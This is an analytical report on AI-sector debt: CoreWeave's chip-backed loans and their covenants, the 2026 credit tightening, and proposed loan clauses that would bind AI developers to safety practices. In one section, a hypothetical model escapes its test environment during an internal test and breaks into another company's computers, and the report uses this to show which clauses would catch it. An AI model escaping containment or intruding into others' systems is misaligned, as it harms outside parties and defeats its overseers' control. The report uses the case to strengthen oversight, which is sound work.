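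The First Data buyout in 2007 remains the clearest case of a maintenance covenant returning to a large loan. Few large borrowers were under similar pressure in October 2026. Companies had extended or refinanced so many loans that the amount due by the end of 2027 had fallen from $56bn at the end of 2025 to $18.9bn, so most could wait for a better market. The wait between March and May had lasted about two months.

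About $140bn of loans to companies rated below investment grade come due in 2028 and another $160bn in 2029, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Goodwin. About a quarter of the loans coming due are rated CCC+ or lower, which makes them the hardest to refinance. If money is still scarce then, those companies will have to accept whatever terms their lenders set.

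## How AI developers and data centers borrow and what their lenders ask for

Some lenders to AI companies still have the regular financial tests that most buyout lenders gave up. In May 2026 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, arranged a $3.1bn loan to buy chips. The loan includes a monthly test of the borrower's income, but CoreWeave's high-yield bonds have no such test. A lender's protections therefore depend a great deal on which of the five main kinds of AI debt it holds.

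### Bonds of large technology companies

Companies such as Meta and Oracle sell bonds to insurers, pension funds and other investors, and spend part of the money on data centers. The bonds are normally unsecured, so investors rely on the company's whole business for repayment. The company does not have to pass regular tests of its earnings.

In late 2025 lenders charged little for lending on these terms. Callanan and Seligson (2025) reported in *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* that some of the bonds paid only about one percentage point a year more than US government debt, or an extra $10m a year on a $1bn bond. Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, doubted that this was enough to compensate lenders for 30 years of uncertainty about the technology.

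### Data center companies that repay from rent

A developer can set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns a single project. Banks or private credit funds lend the vehicle money to build a data center, with the building and its lease as security. The vehicle repays them from the rent, or by refinancing once the tenant has moved in. Lenders look mainly at who the tenant is, how long it has agreed to stay, and when it may cancel the lease.

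Large technology companies used to pay for many of their own sites in cash. Jeffrey Shell of the property firm CBRE told Callanan and Seligson that some now use synthetic leases, which keep part of the liability off their balance sheets but still give them tax relief on depreciation. Owners of finished data centers can also sell insurers and pension funds asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by the rent and divided into slices with different levels of risk.

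Some of these packages are hard to assess. Michelle Russell-Dowe of the investment firm Schroders Capital avoids trusts whose owners can swap the assets every few years, because a lender that has checked today's buildings may later have a claim on different ones.

### Loans secured on chips and customer contracts

CoreWeave sets up a special-purpose vehicle, transfers a customer's contract to it, and has it borrow to buy the chips that will serve the customer. The lenders have a claim on the chips and the contract.

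Private funds made the early loans. KSL reports that Magnetar Capital and Blackstone led a $2.3bn loan in 2023, and that Carlyle and BlackRock joined them in lending $7.5bn in 2024. Banks then began to arrange such loans and sell them to a wider group of investors. The $8.5bn loan of March 2026 was the first chip-backed loan with an investment-grade rating, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised on it.

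| Date | Size | Margin over the benchmark rate | Customer behind the loan | Credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6bn | 4.00 points | OpenAI | – |
| March 2026 | $8.5bn | 2.25 points | Meta | Investment grade (A3) |
| May 2026 | $3.1bn | 4.50 points | Names withheld | – |
| August 2026 | $2.6bn | 5.50 points | Anthropic, possibly with others | Below investment grade (Ba2) |
| End of November 2026 | $4.3bn | 3.25 points (offered) | Meta | Investment grade expected |

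Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* gives the July 2025 margin. CoreWeave announced the March margin, which applies to the loan's floating-rate part. The August margin follows from The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), which put it one percentage point above May's. The last row comes from NDTV Profit's *CoreWeave Kicks Off Sale Of $4.3 Billion Loan Tied To Meta*.

Lenders seem to care more about the borrower's customer than about the chips. All three big agencies rate CoreWeave as junk, yet it could borrow at investment-grade rates against its contracts with Meta. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued those contracts at $19bn or more.

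The August loan had weaker contracts behind it. They run for about three years on average, while the loan runs for about five, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). For the loan's last two years, lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for chips that will by then be several years old. CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in late 2026 that it was renting out older chips again at prices 30% to 50% above those in the original contracts, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog*. Those prices are reassuring for lenders, but the figures come from the company and reflect a market in which computing power was scarce.

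### High-yield debt of companies that rent out computing power

Companies such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, also sell high-yield bonds. CoreWeave's bonds are unsecured debts of the parent company. The company's financing vehicles own many of the chips and have already pledged them to other lenders.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals*, compared seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that each vehicle must use its cash to pay its own loan first. The parent has to pay the bond interest, the money it owes suppliers, and the share of each project that the loans don't cover. Bondholders are therefore in much the same position as second-lien lenders.

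CoreWeave's total debt was about $50bn in October 2026. In the third quarter it paid net interest of $846m out of adjusted EBITDA of $2.26bn and reported a net loss of $709m (CoreWeave, 2026). Its debt was about 5.5 times annualized adjusted EBITDA, which would be ordinary in a buyout. The ratio makes the company look somewhat weaker than it is, because part of the debt paid for equipment that was not yet generating revenue.

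### Credit lines of the AI developers

AI developers also borrow directly. OpenAI announced a $4bn revolving credit line from a group of banks in October 2024, and Anthropic arranged one of $2.5bn in May 2025. Both were private companies and didn't have to publish the agreements. A limit on debt to earnings would make little sense for a developer that loses money, so the banks would need some other test, such as a minimum amount of cash. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, raised $5bn in secured bonds and loans in mid-2025. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has increasingly used off-balance-sheet vehicles like CoreWeave's, NDTV Profit reports.

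The developers matter more to lenders as customers than as borrowers. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave are worth up to $22.4bn, about a sixth of CoreWeave's order backlog, according to *CoreWeave Aktie*, an article on the German investor site AktienCheck. The July 2025 loan paid for equipment to serve OpenAI (CoreWeave, 2025), but the borrower was a CoreWeave vehicle, so the lenders can enforce that vehicle's promises but have none from OpenAI.

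### What CoreWeave's lenders required in May 2026

CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) for the $3.1bn loan is public because the company filed it with the US securities regulator, after blacking out its customers' names and some other details. The borrower is a vehicle called CoreWeave Financing DDTL V. According to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the parent company guarantees the debt, which comes due in November 2031.

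Lenders release the money in stages. The vehicle can draw up to 71.42% of the cost of its equipment, plus fees. For $1bn of equipment, the lenders provide $714m and CoreWeave must find the other $286m. Before most drawings, the supplier must have delivered the equipment, and the data halls must have power and contracts for enough electricity to cover the full term of the customer's contract. These conditions protect the lenders from much of the risk of construction delays.

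After that, the main promises are as follows.

| Subject | What the borrower must do |
|---|---|
| Income | Earn at least 1.35 times its interest and scheduled repayments, measured every month over the last three months |
| Cash | Hold enough for the next three months' interest and one month's repayments |
| Other borrowing | Take on no other debt and pledge no assets, apart from listed exceptions |
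| Payments to its owner | Generally make none during a default, or when the loan payments or cash reserve are short |
| Transfers | Keep important intellectual property out of affiliates that don't guarantee the loan |
| Customer contracts | Get lenders' consent before ending or changing them in a way that could do serious harm |
| Other business | Sell computing services only under the listed contracts, and enter no joint ventures |
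| Interest rates | Fix the rate on at least 95% of the expected debt through hedging contracts |
| Reports | Send monthly installation reports, quarterly operating reports, audited accounts, and the serial numbers of its server racks |
| Inspection | Let the lenders' agent visit the sites and question managers and accountants |

The income test is a fairly tight maintenance covenant, far tighter than a revolver covenant set at 10 times EBITDA. Suppose the vehicle owes $100m in interest and repayments over three months and earns $160m after operating costs. If its income falls by a fifth, to $128m, the ratio drops to 1.28 and the vehicle is in breach, though it still earns $28m more than it owes.

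CoreWeave can repair a breach with an equity cure. In the example, it would put $7m into the vehicle, and the agreement would count that as income. After a cut-off date it can do this in at most three of any four months, which is still often. But the money has to come from CoreWeave, which may be short of cash at the same time as its vehicle. Lenders can't demand repayment before the repair deadline passes, but they don't have to lend any more.

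The income test also begins only after the first full month in which CoreWeave can no longer draw on the loan, so it may not have applied until about November 2026. The cash requirement has applied since lenders first paid out money. If the benchmark rate were 4% and CoreWeave had drawn the whole loan, three months' interest alone would be about $66m.

The rule on intellectual property is a kind of J.Crew blocker. The loan's main collateral is chips and contracts, so perhaps the rule is there because lenders now routinely ask for it.

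If a customer cancels its entire contract or a landlord cancels a lease, the loan can go into default and the lenders can demand repayment. A partial cancellation notice doesn't count under this clause. If a customer contract is on hold or a court has blocked it, the vehicle has 90 days to find a comparable replacement. CoreWeave can also ask lenders to approve certain changes of customer, and under a "snooze you lose" clause, lenders who don't respond within five business days are treated as having consented.

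CoreWeave and its lenders have amended its earlier loans several times. The company signed the *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025) for its May 2024 loan on 29 September 2025, less than 17 months after the original agreement. The second of the five was a "limited waiver and second amendment", according to the index of its filings on BamSEC. It is unclear from the title what the lenders waived or what they got in return. Lenders also amended what appears to be the July 2025 loan on 31 December, five months after it closed. These frequent changes suggest that renegotiating is easier for these lenders than for the funds in an ordinary syndicated loan.

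### The lending rush of 2025

The strict terms on CoreWeave's chip-backed loans were not typical of the whole market. Lenders made at least $175bn of US credit deals related to data centers in 2025 up to 12 December, according to Callanan and Seligson. Two private credit lenders told them that some borrowers were asking to borrow more than the full cost of construction.

One property developer asked to borrow 150% of a data center's cost, arguing that the building would be worth much more once a tenant was paying rent. With such a loan on a $1bn data center, the owner could take out $500m before the tenant had paid anything. If the tenant then left and the building sold for what it cost, the lender would recover two-thirds of its money. The report relies on one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether any lender agreed, but developers are unlikely to ask for such a loan unless they expect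 lenders to consider it.

Credit was cheap again by June 2026, after a scare in late 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* that the developer Applied Digital had sold $1.59bn of junk bonds at 7%, down from the 10% it paid in November, to build a data center for CoreWeave. Investors had also offered CoreWeave more money than it wanted for its March loan.

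### How lenders regained the advantage in 2026

The market began to turn against AI borrowers in the summer. On 29 July CoreWeave raised the yield on its $2.6bn loan tied to Anthropic. La República's *CoreWeave sube rendimiento de préstamo de US$2.6 millones con Anthropic* (2026) presents the increase as a sign of falling confidence in AI debt. The loan closed on 10 August at a margin one percentage point higher than that of May's loan, adding about $26m a year to CoreWeave's interest costs.

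Lenders had treated leases with large companies as nearly certain income. Then Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a claim that events beyond its control excuse it from part of a contract. Oracle wanted to defer payments if a huge data center in New Mexico opened late, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply*, which drew on interviews with more than 30 people involved in data center financing. After the notice, lenders paid more attention to the ways a tenant could delay payment or leave.

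Some contracts let customers leave if the project ran late. One hedge fund turned down a deal because the customer could back out after a delay of more than three months. Lawyers at a leading firm had seen contracts that allowed cancellation after 180 days. Suppose rent of $100m a year is meant to repay an $800m loan. If the customer leaves before the building opens, the lender has a claim on an unfinished data center with no tenant, at a time when other customers may be leaving too.

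Investors then sold off CoreWeave's stock and bonds. By 16 October, some of its bonds yielded 15% to 16%, and insuring $10m of its debt against default cost about $1.2m a year, according to KSL.

In the same week, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were trying to sell a $5bn loan for Volta, a neocloud building a project in Norway with backing from Anthropic. They had to raise the discount and the interest rate, which pushed the yield above 11%. Bloomberg found that at least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and leveraged loan markets then had yields of 10% or more.

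CleanSpark, one of the weaker borrowers, had to offer investors large concessions even though it was developing a data center for Meta, The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* reported.

Banks were also nearing their lending limits. The head of technology lending at a large European bank told Bloomberg that it was close to the most it could lend to the sector. Selling such debt, or passing on its risk, could take five months, and the bank couldn't reuse the money until then. Some insurers that usually take on part of the risk had said months earlier that they were near their own limits. These limits affect bargaining power because a bank that has reached its limit can't lend more, even at a higher rate.

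Safe borrowers were paying more too. Yields on the highest-rated data center bonds rose from less than 5% at the start of 2026 to close to 7% by the autumn. Investment-grade technology bonds yielded about 6%, up 1.4 percentage points from a year earlier.

### November and December 2026

CoreWeave's position improved briefly in November. It forecast higher revenue, and its chief executive cancelled plans to sell some of his shares. Its bonds due in 2031 rose to about 82% of face value on 12 November, according to Asianet Newsable's *CoreWeave’s Bonds Signal Cooling Investor Angst On Elevated Debt Load*. The recovery was over by the end of the month, when its bonds due in 2032 traded below 75% of face value and yielded about 16.7%, and the cost of insuring its debt had reached new highs.

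At almost the same time, CoreWeave offered investors the $4.3bn loan to one of its vehicles, secured by chips for Meta, at 3.25 points over the benchmark rate. Orders came to more than $10bn, according to *CoreWeave Aktie*. Agrawal had put the cost of such financing at 7% to 7.5%, more than nine points below the yield on the 2032 bonds.

The vehicle's lenders would collect from Meta before any money reached the parent, while the bondholders depended on what was left over from all of CoreWeave's projects. Protections for the vehicle's lenders, such as the ban on payments to the parent when a vehicle's cash reserve is short, can hurt the bondholders. A weak month at several vehicles could cut off the money that pays the bond interest.

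Lenders' confidence in a contract depends on their confidence in the customer. According to *CoreWeave Aktie*, CoreWeave's shares fell on 4 December after the Wall Street Journal reported that its customer OpenAI would miss its fourth-quarter revenue target by almost 20%.

### What lenders asked for

Lenders mostly asked for higher returns, as investors in ordinary leveraged loans did in October. The closest comparison is between the loans CoreWeave raised against Meta's contracts in March and November. Both had terms of about six years and were rated investment grade or expected to be. The margin on the November loan was a full percentage point higher, which would cost about $43m a year on $4.3bn, and investors could also buy that loan at a discount of 1% to 1.5%.

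CoreWeave's May and August loans both required income of at least 1.35 times interest and repayments. CoreWeave persuaded the August lenders to accept shorter customer contracts than before, which its announcement presented as an advance because it could now borrow against a wider range of customers. For the extra risk, the lenders received an interest margin of 5.5 points, up from 4.5 in May, but no stricter test as far as the published terms show.

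Some lenders did ask for different terms. According to *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026), Volta's loan included a provision tied to a credit rating. Such clauses usually raise the interest rate, or give lenders some other right, if a rating falls or fails to reach a set level. It is unclear whose rating Volta's clause uses. If it is the rating of Anthropic or another company supporting the project, the clause would give lenders a right when the customer's credit weakens, before it has missed a payment.

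Other lenders protected themselves by choosing projects more carefully. James Martin of the bank SMBC told Reuters, in the article that KSL carried, that investors preferred data centers close to opening. KKR avoided remote sites, which would be hard to reuse after a lease ended, and Carlyle passed up several deals to avoid lending too much to one sector. In an October paper, Carlyle urged lenders to set limits on their total AI lending before the boom went further.

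The Reuters article also forecasts that lenders could demand less debt, stronger covenants and tighter limits on reliance on a single customer if borrowing costs stayed high. The reports on the autumn's deals don't show that lenders had obtained new maintenance covenants from borrowers that lacked them.

Borrowers had ways to avoid the harshest demands. CoreWeave expected about $9bn in customer prepayments in the three months after its November results, and Agrawal said the company wouldn't sell more high-yield debt through 2027 at current yields. CoreWeave estimated that it needed less than $5bn of new money at the parent company to serve the customers it had already signed for 2027. A company that can wait to borrow doesn't have to give bondholders better terms, even if its existing bonds are trading badly. Smaller neoclouds without large prepayments have less choice, and Musk warned that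 hundreds of them could fail if they lost access to new financing.

### Whether any loan has a term on AI safety

The covenants and default clauses in CoreWeave's May 2026 agreement contain no terms on AI safety, including the testing of AI models, the reporting of AI incidents and how customers may use the chips, though CoreWeave blacked out parts of the text.

This evidence covers only one loan. CoreWeave's other filed agreements might differ, and so might the private credit lines of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg and Reuters described prices, customers and collateral in the 2026 deals and mentioned no safety terms, but news reports rarely cover such clauses. Establishing that no loan has safety terms would require searching the filed agreements of all the AI borrowers.

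The agreement requires the borrower to obey environmental and data protection laws and to have policies against bribery, money laundering and breaches of sanctions. The borrower must also obey other laws, including ones passed after it signed the loan, so a future AI safety law would be covered if it applied to a company that owns chips and rents them out. But breaking an environmental, data protection or other general law matters under the loan only if it could seriously harm the borrower's business or its ability to repay. A dangerous use of the chips that did CoreWeave no harm would not break these promises.

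One of the default clauses could work against safety. If a court stopped a customer contract because the customer's AI system was dangerous, the vehicle would have 90 days to replace the contract before its lenders could demand repayment. The clause protects lenders from lost income regardless of the cause, so it gives both the borrower and its lenders a motive to keep the chips running.

The rules on bribery, money laundering and sanctions are stricter than the others. A borrower that fails to maintain the required policies is in default immediately, while one that breaks the data protection rule has 30 days to fix the breach. The agreement also forbids the borrower to use the money in any way that would put the lenders in breach of sanctions. Lenders evidently insist on conduct rules when they could be punished for what a borrower does.

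## What a safety covenant would say

A safety covenant is a loan clause that requires an AI developer or data center operator to follow stated safety practices. It would need the same parts as a financial covenant. The table compares a safety covenant with the income test in CoreWeave's May 2026 loan.

| Part | Income covenant | Safety covenant |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Earn enough to cover interest and repayments | Keep agreed safeguards in place, such as protection against theft of a model |
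| Test | A ratio of at least 1.35, every month | An auditor's finding, or a plain fact such as whether a licence is in force |
| Who certifies | Usually a finance officer of the borrower, from accounts that an outside firm audits once a year | An outside safety auditor, or an officer of the borrower between audits |
| Time to cure | The owner can add cash before a deadline | A set period to restore the safeguards |
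| Remedy | Lenders stop lending, then can demand repayment | The same, or a halt to new training |

Lenders could test safety as often as they test a borrower's finances, typically every quarter or half-year according to Sidley's *The Lucrative AI Debt Market Disrupting Traditional Debt Lending*.

Certifying the result would be harder. Anyone with the borrower's accounts can calculate a ratio, but AI safety has no agreed unit of measurement, so lenders would have to rely on an expert's judgment, as they already do when they lend against ships.

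### Ships, aircraft and chip exports

A ship loan typically requires the owner to keep the ship "in class", which means that a classification society, such as Lloyd's Register or DNV, has inspected the hull and machinery and found that they meet its published rules. The society surveys the ship every year and more thoroughly every five years. The owner usually also has to make any repairs the society requires by its deadline, and needs the lender's consent to move to another society. Without the consent rule, the owner, who pays the society, could shop around for a more lenient one.

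Lenders want these terms because the ship is their collateral. A ship that loses its class will struggle to find customers and may lose its insurance. Under the Institute Time Clauses (Hulls), a standard London wording, cover ends automatically if the ship's class expires or the society withdraws it, though a ship at sea stays covered until it reaches port. If an uninsured $60m ship sank, a lender owed $40m would have a claim on a company with few other assets.

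Aircraft loans typically require the airline to keep the aircraft's certificate of airworthiness in force and to follow an approved maintenance programme. A grounded aircraft earns nothing, and gaps in its maintenance records reduce its resale value. Some agreements excuse the airline if the regulator grounds every aircraft of that type.

The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. If a customer trains a dangerous model on CoreWeave's chips, the chips keep their value and most of the harm falls on outsiders. CoreWeave's lender loses money only if the customer stops paying, for example because a court or regulator has shut down its work. A loan to the developer itself is closer to a ship loan, because an accident could destroy the business that repays the debt.

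Lenders to AI companies have started to write another sort of conduct rule. Citigroup and JPMorgan added terms to a loan of up to $6.6bn that make the borrower, Bridge Data Centres, responsible for following US rules on chip exports, according to *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg article. Bridge is a Singapore company owned by Bain Capital. The terms are more specific than the usual sanctions wording, and the banks could call a default if they found a breach. Bridge used to sell computing power to Megaspeed, which the US is investigating over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The loan documents could still change, and some lenders were still making extra checks on 26 November, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*.

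A proposed $300m loan to GMI Cloud, to buy chips for a data center in Thailand, goes further. GMI would have to repay everything early if its customer, the Chinese technology company Tencent, were added to a US list of restricted parties, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*. So a lender can make a clause depend on the customer's status as well as the borrower's conduct.

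These clauses are easy to test because a customer is either on the list or not. There is no comparable official list of AI developers that have failed a safety standard. The banks also have their own strong reason to want the clauses. Bankers in Asia and Europe told Bloomberg that US banks face the greater risk if something goes wrong.

### Sample clauses

A maintenance version would apply whatever the borrower was doing:

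> The Borrower shall have the safeguards in Schedule A in place on the last day of each quarter and, within 45 days after that day, shall send the lenders an Approved Auditor's certificate confirming this.

An incurrence version would apply only when the borrower took a named step:

> The Borrower shall not train or release a model above the Capability Level unless an Approved Auditor has first certified that the safeguards in Schedule B are in place.

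The incurrence version does not restrict a borrower until it builds a more powerful model, so a developer would probably accept it more readily. But its effect depends on how the agreement defines the capability level, much as a debt limit depends on the definition of EBITDA. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that could fit two years of AI progress into one. In April 2026 it had to clarify that this meant faster progress in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers (Anthropic, 2026). In February it had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective.

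Lenders could instead set the level by the amount of computation used in training. That is easier to check, especially for a lender to the data center, but it is a crude guide to what a model can do.

Two more clauses would support these. One is a duty to report:

> The Borrower shall tell the lenders of any Serious Safety Incident within 72 hours of discovering it, whether or not the Borrower has released the model.

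The other is a condition for drawing money:

> No lender has to advance further money while a Serious Safety Incident remains unresolved.

Lenders are considering similar conditions for chip exports. After the US tightened its rules in November 2026, lenders may require borrowers to show a US licence before drawing money to buy chips, a lawyer at Reed Smith said in The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny*. He added that data center operators may ask their customers who will use the computing power, and require them to report changes in use. A safety covenant in a data center loan would bind the operator, which trains no models, so the operator could ask its customers for safety reports in the same way and pass them on to its lenders.

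A drawing condition only works while the borrower still has money left to draw. It would suit a revolver or a loan like CoreWeave's, which lenders pay out in stages, but would do nothing in a term loan that the borrower has already received in full.

### An incident during an internal test

Suppose a developer has a $3bn credit line with all four clauses. It obtains a certificate and trains a new model. On 10 February, during an internal test, the model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computers. The developer, which has no plans to release the model, stops the test and repairs the failed safeguard by 20 March. It had intended to draw $200m on 1 March.

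| Clause | What the lenders get |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | Nothing, because the safeguards are back in place on 31 March and the certificate is clean |
| Incurrence | Nothing, because the developer had its certificate before training and has released nothing |
| Reporting | Notice by 13 February, but no right to act on it |
| Drawing condition | A right to refuse the $200m until the developer resolves the incident |

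Both main clauses fail. A company can avoid a springing covenant by repaying its revolver just before the quarter ends, and the maintenance clause has the same flaw. Even if the lenders required the safeguards "at all times" and had the certificate list every lapse, the certificate would not be due until 15 May, more than three months after the break-in.

The incurrence clause needs to cover more steps, including using a model inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.0, extends its regular risk reports to internal models that pose significant extra risks, including at least any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. The lenders could also suspend the certificate after a serious incident, and the developer would then need a new one before resuming work on the model.

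The reporting clause depends on how it defines an incident, and copying a definition from the law would save argument. A new Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and regularly summarize the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Illinois modelled the law on those of California and New York. California's definition of a critical safety incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a clause that borrowed it might not cover a break-in that hurt nobody. Lenders who wanted to hear about such cases would have to write their own definition.

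Failing to report an incident should breach the covenant. Reporting one should not itself put the developer in default, because its staff would then have a reason to describe a serious incident as a minor one.

### Time to cure and the remedy

Anthropic's record shows why a borrower would insist on time to cure a missed deadline. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It said the delay had improved the evaluations and posed minimal risk. Under a loan that required those evaluations on time and allowed no cure period, the company would have been in default on the whole loan.

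A developer can cure a late evaluation by finishing it, but it can't recover a model that someone has stolen and copied. A safety covenant could vary the cure period by subject, as CoreWeave's agreement does, and allow 30 days for a late certificate but none for concealing an incident.

Borrowers may try to stretch the period. Private equity firms have begun to ask for clauses that would suspend lenders' remedies when the borrower blames a default on disruption from AI, according to Bloomberg's *Acts of God Meet Acts of AI*. H.I.G. Capital obtained one in a €470m loan for Terras Group, an engineering and construction services company. Lenders got similar wording removed from a much larger loan for Bain Capital's purchase of Everllence, an engine maker. In a loan to an AI developer, such a clause might suspend lenders' remedies even when the borrower's own model had caused the default.

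Demanding repayment is a poor remedy. A developer that has just had a serious accident probably couldn't repay $1bn at once, and bankruptcy would put its safety staff out of work. If the lenders had a claim on the model, they would have to sell it, perhaps to a less careful owner. Charging a higher interest margin instead would leave the developer with less money for repairs.

It would make more sense for a breach to stop the dangerous activity. For example, the covenant could bar the developer from training or using any model above the capability level until an auditor had certified the repair. The lenders could then refuse new money and keep the right to demand repayment for a developer that ignored the ban. They would probably prefer to let the auditor decide when work could resume. Under US environmental law, a lender that takes part in managing a polluted site can lose its protection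 from the cleanup costs, and lenders may fear similar claims over AI.

### The policy as amended or the policy as signed

Schedules A and B have to list the safeguards. Most lenders couldn't write such a list, so the obvious shortcut is to require the borrower to follow its own published safety policy. The agreement must then specify whether the borrower is bound by the policy as it stood at signing or as the borrower later amends it.

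*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* says that the first version of Anthropic's policy implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as containing a commitment to pause.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments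 that they have contained the risk, and its own safeguards lag behind theirs. The first commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Suppose Anthropic had signed a five-year loan in May 2025, when version 2.2 of its policy took effect, with a covenant to follow its policy. (Anthropic did arrange a credit line that month, but the terms are private.) In 2027 the company trains a model without the safeguards that version 2.2 required, because rivals are doing the same.

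| Wording | Result in 2027 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| "as in force at signing" | Breach | The text goes out of date |
| "as amended from time to time" | Probably no breach | The borrower can rewrite its own covenant |
| "as amended, except for changes that materially weaken it" | Depends on who judges the change | Lenders and borrower may disagree about what is weaker |

The "as amended" wording lets the borrower change its obligations under the covenant without its lenders' consent. A company needs the votes of a majority of its lenders to loosen a debt limit, but Anthropic can change this policy with the approval of its board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body. After overdue evaluations in 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work, and lenders under such a covenant would have had no say in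 the change.

Binding the borrower to the old text also has drawbacks. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them after May 2025. Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.0 introduced the risk reports, and version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of them and approve the choice of reviewer. A lender with the 2025 text would have had no right to these additions. Fixed text may also have gaps, as the first version did because Anthropic hadn't yet written the measures for its more dangerous future models.

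Loan agreements have dealt with a similar problem in accounting. When US accounting rules changed to put most leases on company balance sheets, some companies' reported debt rose even though they had not borrowed more. Many agreements therefore calculate covenants under the old rules until the lenders and borrower agree on an adjustment, an arrangement known as "frozen GAAP". This works because accountants can calculate the same ratio under both sets of rules.

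A safety policy has no ratio to recalculate, and version 3.0 was stricter than its predecessor on disclosure but looser on pausing. The third wording in the table would therefore invite a dispute over whether the policy as a whole had become weaker. It would be clearer to fix a few specific promises, such as not training above a stated level without certified safeguards, and let the rest of the policy change. Lenders could require a larger majority to waive those promises. But the promises would have to be chosen at signing, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations or safeguards future models will need.

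### Who could certify

Illinois will soon require an audit that a safety covenant could use. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in early July 2026, is the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). A lender could adopt the audit as the covenant's test at little extra cost to the borrower.

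The audits won't begin until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A loan signed at the end of 2026 would run for at least a year without one. The audits are also annual, so a covenant tested quarterly would need other evidence between them. Lenders could accept an officer's certificate each quarter and an outside audit once a year, as they do for company accounts.

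The law requires the developer to write its own safety framework and update it every year. To the extent that the auditor checks whether the developer followed that framework, a weaker framework would make the audit easier to pass. Anthropic's policy commits the company to a similar outside review about once a year, covering procedure and not "substantive outcomes". A clean audit of this kind would show a lender that the company had done what it said, which is useful but doesn't establish that its models are safe.

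AB 1405, a bill introduced in California in 2025, proposed a public registry in which AI auditors would enroll before carrying out audits required by state law. It also proposed a way for people to report misconduct. A loan agreement could define an "Approved Auditor" as one on such a registry. Enrollment would make it easier to check an auditor's record but would be weak evidence that the auditor could test an advanced model.

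In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" and to have a committee of independent directors receive the reports, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls they promised include ensuring that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways, which happened in the example.

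The accord is voluntary and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. A loan could make part of the accord enforceable by requiring the borrower to keep an outside auditor and send the auditor's reports to the lenders as well as the board. The signatories have said they are committed to the audits, but they may not want lenders to read confidential findings.

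Lenders would also need rules on auditors' independence. Anthropic says its outside reviewers can have no financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on it and similar companies for their income. It also concedes that no well-established organizations do this work. A ship lender can choose from several classification societies with long records, but a lender to an AI developer might find only a handful of qualified auditors, most of them hoping for more work from the same few developers.

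An auditor's opinion can work as a covenant test. Many loan agreements already put a company in breach if the auditor of its annual accounts expresses doubt that it can stay in business. But an auditor who knows that a bad report could put a client in default on billions of dollars will be under pressure to soften it. This is another reason to prefer a remedy that stops new training over one that demands repayment.

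### A published proposal

*Lenders Beware* (March 2026), by the law firm Goulston & Storrs in National Law Review, suggests AI terms for loans to any company that depends heavily on AI, not only developers. Lenders could require the borrower to maintain "reasonable AI governance frameworks", internal controls and risk management policies. They could also ask for reports of serious model failures, data incidents, regulators' inquiries and lawsuits over AI.

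The firm also suggests having borrowers state that they know of no misuse of their models. Borrowers often have to repeat such statements each time they draw money. If they had to repeat this one, a developer that knew of misuse couldn't truthfully do so, and the lenders could refuse to advance more.

The proposal is looser than the sample clauses above. It has no outside certifier, no capability level and no rule on training or releasing models, and a court might have to decide what counts as "reasonable". It is meant to protect repayment. The firm describes the governance covenants as early warnings of disruption or damage to the borrower's reputation, which is the traditional reason for a maintenance covenant. On this view, an AI system that endangered the public without hurting the borrower's business would be a lesser concern.

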